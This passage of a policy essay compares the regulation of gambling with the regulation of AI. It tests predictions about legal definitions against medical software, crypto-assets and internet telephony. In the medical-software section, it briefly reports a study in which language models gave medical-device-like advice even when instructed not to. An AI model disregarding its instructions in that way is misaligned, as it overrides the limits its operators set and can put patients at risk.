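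| Legislators will patch computing thresholds before replacing them | An exception or a new number upsets fewer people than a new test | Congress exempted fantasy sports from its 2006 payments law and kept the rest | California's AB 1 would lower the threshold but still count training compute | California or the EU abandons training compute without first adjusting the rule |
| Companies will change the feature a law names if that costs them little | Customers barely notice the change | ClubWPT Gold dropped its second currency before California's ban was signed | Nvidia slowed a chip to fit export limits; no similar case involving a model is public | Two years after a law puts costly duties on agents, no seller has altered a product to avoid them |
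| Neither Congress nor the US Supreme Court will settle who answers for an agent's mistakes before 2030 | Companies launch products in weeks, while courts wait for a dispute | Pennsylvania had an estimated 70,000 skill machines before its highest court ruled | The Perplexity ruling took nine months and left tort claims open | A federal statute or Supreme Court ruling settles the question by the end of 2029 |
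| If Congress creates a federal AI category that displaces state law, a developer will use it against a state | One lenient set of rules is cheaper than many strict ones | Kalshi used its federal exchange licence to resist state betting laws | None in court, because no federal agency licenses frontier models | Three years after such a law, no developer has tried it |

The prediction about labels is the safest but the least informative, because laws differ between places in most fields. It also applies only to agents. Several American legislatures have copied California's definition of a frontier model, which shows that legislatures can agree on wording when one state goes first and companies want uniform rules. Even then, courts may apply the same words differently, as they have with the predominance test.

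New York fits poorly with the prediction that regulators will patch a test before replacing it. Nine months after the legislature passed the original bill, the state replaced a test based on spending with one based on revenue. Replacement may come first when few companies have had time to plan around the old test.

The gambling record is also a biased sample. Nobody goes to court over whether roulette is gambling, so the recorded disputes make classification look harder than it usually is. Many AI products will presumably be easy to classify too.

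### Where gambling and AI differ

A roulette wheel works much as it did in 1900, and the Pennsylvania Skill machine was still on sale when the court finally classified it. AI products may be obsolete before a court rules on them. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, the computing needed to train a model to a given ability fell by almost three-quarters in the nine months that the Perplexity ruling took. Legislators may therefore have to replace a computing threshold much sooner than they had to replace the definition of gambling, so the prediction about patching is the most likely of the five to fail.

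Gambling mostly harms the people who play and their families, while an AI agent can harm people who never chose to use one. Some of them are large companies with the money to sue, as Amazon did, so courts may face questions about agents sooner than they did about skill machines. A disaster could also push a legislature to rewrite the law at once, as the 2008 financial crisis did with swaps. Gambling law has rarely faced such a sudden shock. The 2015 fantasy sports scandal brought in regulators within weeks, but it began with one employee winning $350,000.

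Unlike a slot machine, which has one use, a general-purpose agent can do tasks as different as ordering paper and screening job applicants. A single label for the whole product is therefore less informative, and disputes may depend on what someone used it for. The closest gambling precedent is the case of packs sold inside a football video game, and courts disagreed about how to classify them.

Thousands of shops and websites have offered gambling, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A regulator can get to know each of these companies, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, so officials can correct a poor definition without waiting for a court. The gambling record is therefore a weaker guide to regulating frontier models, but not to regulating agents, which a hobbyist can build.

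Judges and legislators also long regarded gambling as a vice, which helps explain the criminal penalties and the poor treatment of poker. Few legislators see AI that way. When the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity, it worried about limiting consumers' choices, a concern that seldom helped owners of gambling machines in court. The gambling record therefore probably overstates how often courts will stretch an old prohibition to cover a new AI product.

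### Medical software

A pattern drawn from gambling cases alone could result from choosing cases that fit it. Disputes over medical software, crypto-assets and internet telephony provide a check on the pattern, because regulators in those fields also had to fit new products into old categories.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software, which advises doctors about patients, out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers, explains that a software function must meet four conditions to qualify:

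- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition resembles a predominance test, with the doctor's judgement in place of skill. The FDA also acknowledges that some of its categories divide a continuum. It treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings remains a device.

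The FDA issued draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and final guidance in September 2022, almost six years after Congress acted. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute. In January 2026 the agency conceded one point but kept its overall approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It still treats software that gives a single specific answer as a device, but it will not enforce the law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

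A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for this exception. If the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA will still regulate it, presumably because a doctor in a hurry cannot check the reasoning. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency did all this without asking for public comment. Its commissioner said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

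Regulators of medical decision-support software have so far followed the gambling pattern closely. They started slowly and made an exception instead of writing a new test. Labels also differ between jurisdictions, and Europe moved towards stricter rules while the United States relaxed its own. European law once let hospitals use decision-support software without certification, according to *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective*, but a 2017 regulation widened the definition of a device to include it. Software that informs a treatment decision now falls into a class that requires outside approval by default, and into a higher class if a mistake could cause serious harm. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds the line between informing a decision and driving it hard to draw, because the law classifies software by its intended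 purpose, while its influence depends on how doctors behave. A coding assistant raises the same difficulty when its user approves every command without reading it.

Medical law differs from the gambling pattern because Congress and the FDA classify each software function separately. One product can therefore contain both a regulated function and an unregulated one, and nobody has to decide whether the whole product is mainly a device. The Dutch and Austrian courts, by contrast, had to decide whether FIFA as a whole was mainly a game of skill.

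General-purpose chatbots make this arrangement harder to maintain. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular language models, neither authorised by the FDA as a device, readily gave the kind of advice a medical device gives. They did this even when instructed not to, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. A seller can truthfully say it never intended its chatbot for diagnosis, even though people use it that way.

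Health chatbots are harder to defend on those grounds. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, call ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. The agency's guidance supports part of their argument, since it treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device, although other policies exempt some low-risk products. Software for doctors may also be hard to defend. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a doctor cannot review the basis for a language model's recommendation, because the explanation a model writes afterwards is not the process that produced the answer.

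### Crypto-assets

The question for crypto-assets was whether they are securities, which companies generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling to the public. The main test comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about plots in an orange grove. A deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest money, in a common enterprise, expecting profits from the efforts of others. Like the definition of gambling, the *Howey* test has three elements and depends on how the deal works, not what the seller calls it.

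The SEC applied this test to crypto in a 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO, and afterwards mostly by suing companies, which critics called "regulation by enforcement". The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) concedes that regulators, courts and businesses had reached "divergent views" on how the test applied. In a summary, the SEC also admitted that it had not addressed the unique aspects of these markets in more than a decade.

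In March 2026 the two agencies sorted crypto-assets into five categories, including collectibles, stablecoins and "digital securities". The interpretation replaced SEC staff's 2019 framework but left the Howey test in place, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court. Congress has also dealt with crypto piece by piece. It passed a law on stablecoins in 2025, but the Clarity Act, a bill that would have set general rules, suffered "a stinging defeat" in the Senate that September (Nam, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*, 2026). The bill failed on a procedural vote (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026), so senators could still bring it back.

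Crypto businesses had argued for years that the transaction should be classified, not the token. The law firm Chapman, in *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026), reads the interpretation as accepting that view. Suppose a company sells tokens and promises to build a network that will make them valuable. Buyers have an investment contract while they depend on that promise, but once the company has kept the promise, the token can separate from the contract. A later sale of the same token can then have a different legal status. An AI agent's status could similarly change when its user turns off the approval step.

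Crypto fits the gambling pattern in most respects, including how a company might redesign its product to avoid a legal definition. It can give tokens away in an "airdrop" and argue that nobody invested any money, much as a sweepstakes operator points to its free entries. But the two fields are not independent, since both involve speculation and the CFTC regulates parts of both, so some resemblance is unsurprising. The clearest difference is that the two federal agencies published a joint interpretation on crypto, while the CFTC and the states went to court over Kalshi.

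### Internet telephony

Telephone companies in the United States have long owed special duties, such as connecting calls from rival networks. It was unclear whether companies that carry calls over the internet owed the same duties. Congress defined telecommunications in 1996 as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that one service, which let its members call each other online, was an unregulated "information service". The FCC did not decide how to classify internet calling in general.

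More than twenty years later it still hasn't. The FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025) reports that 74.5 percent of residential wireline voice service now runs on internet technology, and requests public comment on the same question. NASUCA (2022), an association of state consumer advocates, argued that people who use these services "are simply making a phone call". The Communications Workers of America, a union, petitioned the FCC again in May 2026, according to Roth Jackson's *VoIP, Title II, and the Briar Patch*.

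In the meantime the FCC extended telephone duties one at a time, beginning with emergency calls in 2005. Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC regulation of One-Way Interconnected VoIP Services* lists later additions, including disability access, customer privacy and contributions to the fund that subsidises phone service. These duties apply mainly to services that can both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it. Customers could therefore call an ambulance through a service that the FCC had not classified.

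The FCC's emergency-call rules for internet phone services depart most clearly from the gambling record, in which one label usually brings a licence, a tax, an age limit and criminal penalties together. The rules attach a duty to what a service can do without settling its wider category. The drawback is that the FCC's authority remains uncertain. Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer group, argues that the agency must classify these services as telecommunications or "forfeit regulatory authority over voice service entirely". That may overstate the danger, since a court upheld the rules in 2006, but judges now owe agencies less deference than they did then.

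Companies behaved more as the gambling record would suggest. AT&T argued that it did not owe the usual fees on some long-distance calls because it carried the middle part of each call over internet technology. Its customers used ordinary telephones and noticed no difference, and the FCC rejected the argument in 2004. In 2003, Minnesota tried to regulate the internet calling company Vonage as a telephone company. Vonage went to the FCC, which overrode the state in 2004 on the grounds that nobody could separate calls within Minnesota from other calls. Companies outside gambling have therefore used Kalshi's strategy too.

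| Prediction | Medical software | Crypto-assets | Internet telephony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels for one product | Yes, between the US and the EU | Yes, among courts and regulators | Partly; the FCC left most services unlabelled |
| Patches before replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes, one duty at a time |
| Cheap redesigns | Possible, but no clear case | Arguably, through airdrops | Yes, by AT&T |
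| Wide use before a settled answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One regulator used against another | No | No, the agencies cooperated | Yes, by Vonage |

Three fields are too few for a statistical test, and all three are known for their disputes. But they support the predictions about patching and delay better than those about redesign and choice of regulator, which seem to depend on how much a company stands to gain.

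### Analogies in AI policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to an alien mind. Three of them now appear in legal arguments about AI. "Tool" suggests that AI needs no special treatment, "agent" raises old questions about whether a representative serves its client, and "frontier" suggests a dangerous place with little law.

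An analogy can influence policy without determining it. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "virus" version gave more weight to public health measures, but most of them still preferred law enforcement. Officials often reason by analogy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of people involved in AI governance, records participants comparing AI with other technologies and describes reusing existing definitions as a way to reduce the work of governing something new.

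Maas warns that an analogy can hide others that fit equally well, miss an important trait, or suggest one that isn't there. Statutory definitions carry a similar risk, which he calls "governance misspecification", when a legal term no longer serves its purpose. American export rules of the 1990s set fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not account for computers improving. The Outer Space Treaty restricted nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. Neither example involves gambling, so the problem of outdated definitions does not depend on the gambling comparison.

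*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the more basic objection that AI is distinctive enough to strain all old frameworks, though it accepts that policymakers often borrow them successfully. For example, rules based on risk work poorly for systems that change unpredictably, and rules based on individual rights don't address the way AI reorganises decisions across a society. It calls this the "analogy trap" and argues that the law should recognise AI systems as actors in society instead of tools. On that view, gambling law would be an especially poor guide, because a slot machine makes no decisions on anyone's behalf.

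Comparisons with nuclear weapons face the same objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) replies that researchers use that comparison for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as getting people to discuss ambitious proposals. This is a fair defence of analogies in general, but not of forecasts based on them, which require some similarity between the things compared.

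*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a better defence of historical comparison. It draws lessons from how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data, but says AI companies need not have the same motives or follow the same path. A historical case can show that a mechanism exists, and researchers can then look for it in AI. Maas similarly recommends asking what an analogy brings out and what it hides. The gambling comparison brings out evasion and disputes over wording but hides the speed of change and the harm to outsiders.

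The five predictions depend less on whether AI resembles gambling than on whether legislatures, courts and companies behave as they did before. There is some reason to expect this, since legislators still copy definitions from one another, courts still resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused, and companies still gain by dropping a feature that customers don't value. The objection that AI is new would be much stronger if those institutions changed too. For example, if a legislature let an agency rewrite its definition of a frontier model every few months, the slow patching of gambling law would be a poor guide to how AI regulation would develop.
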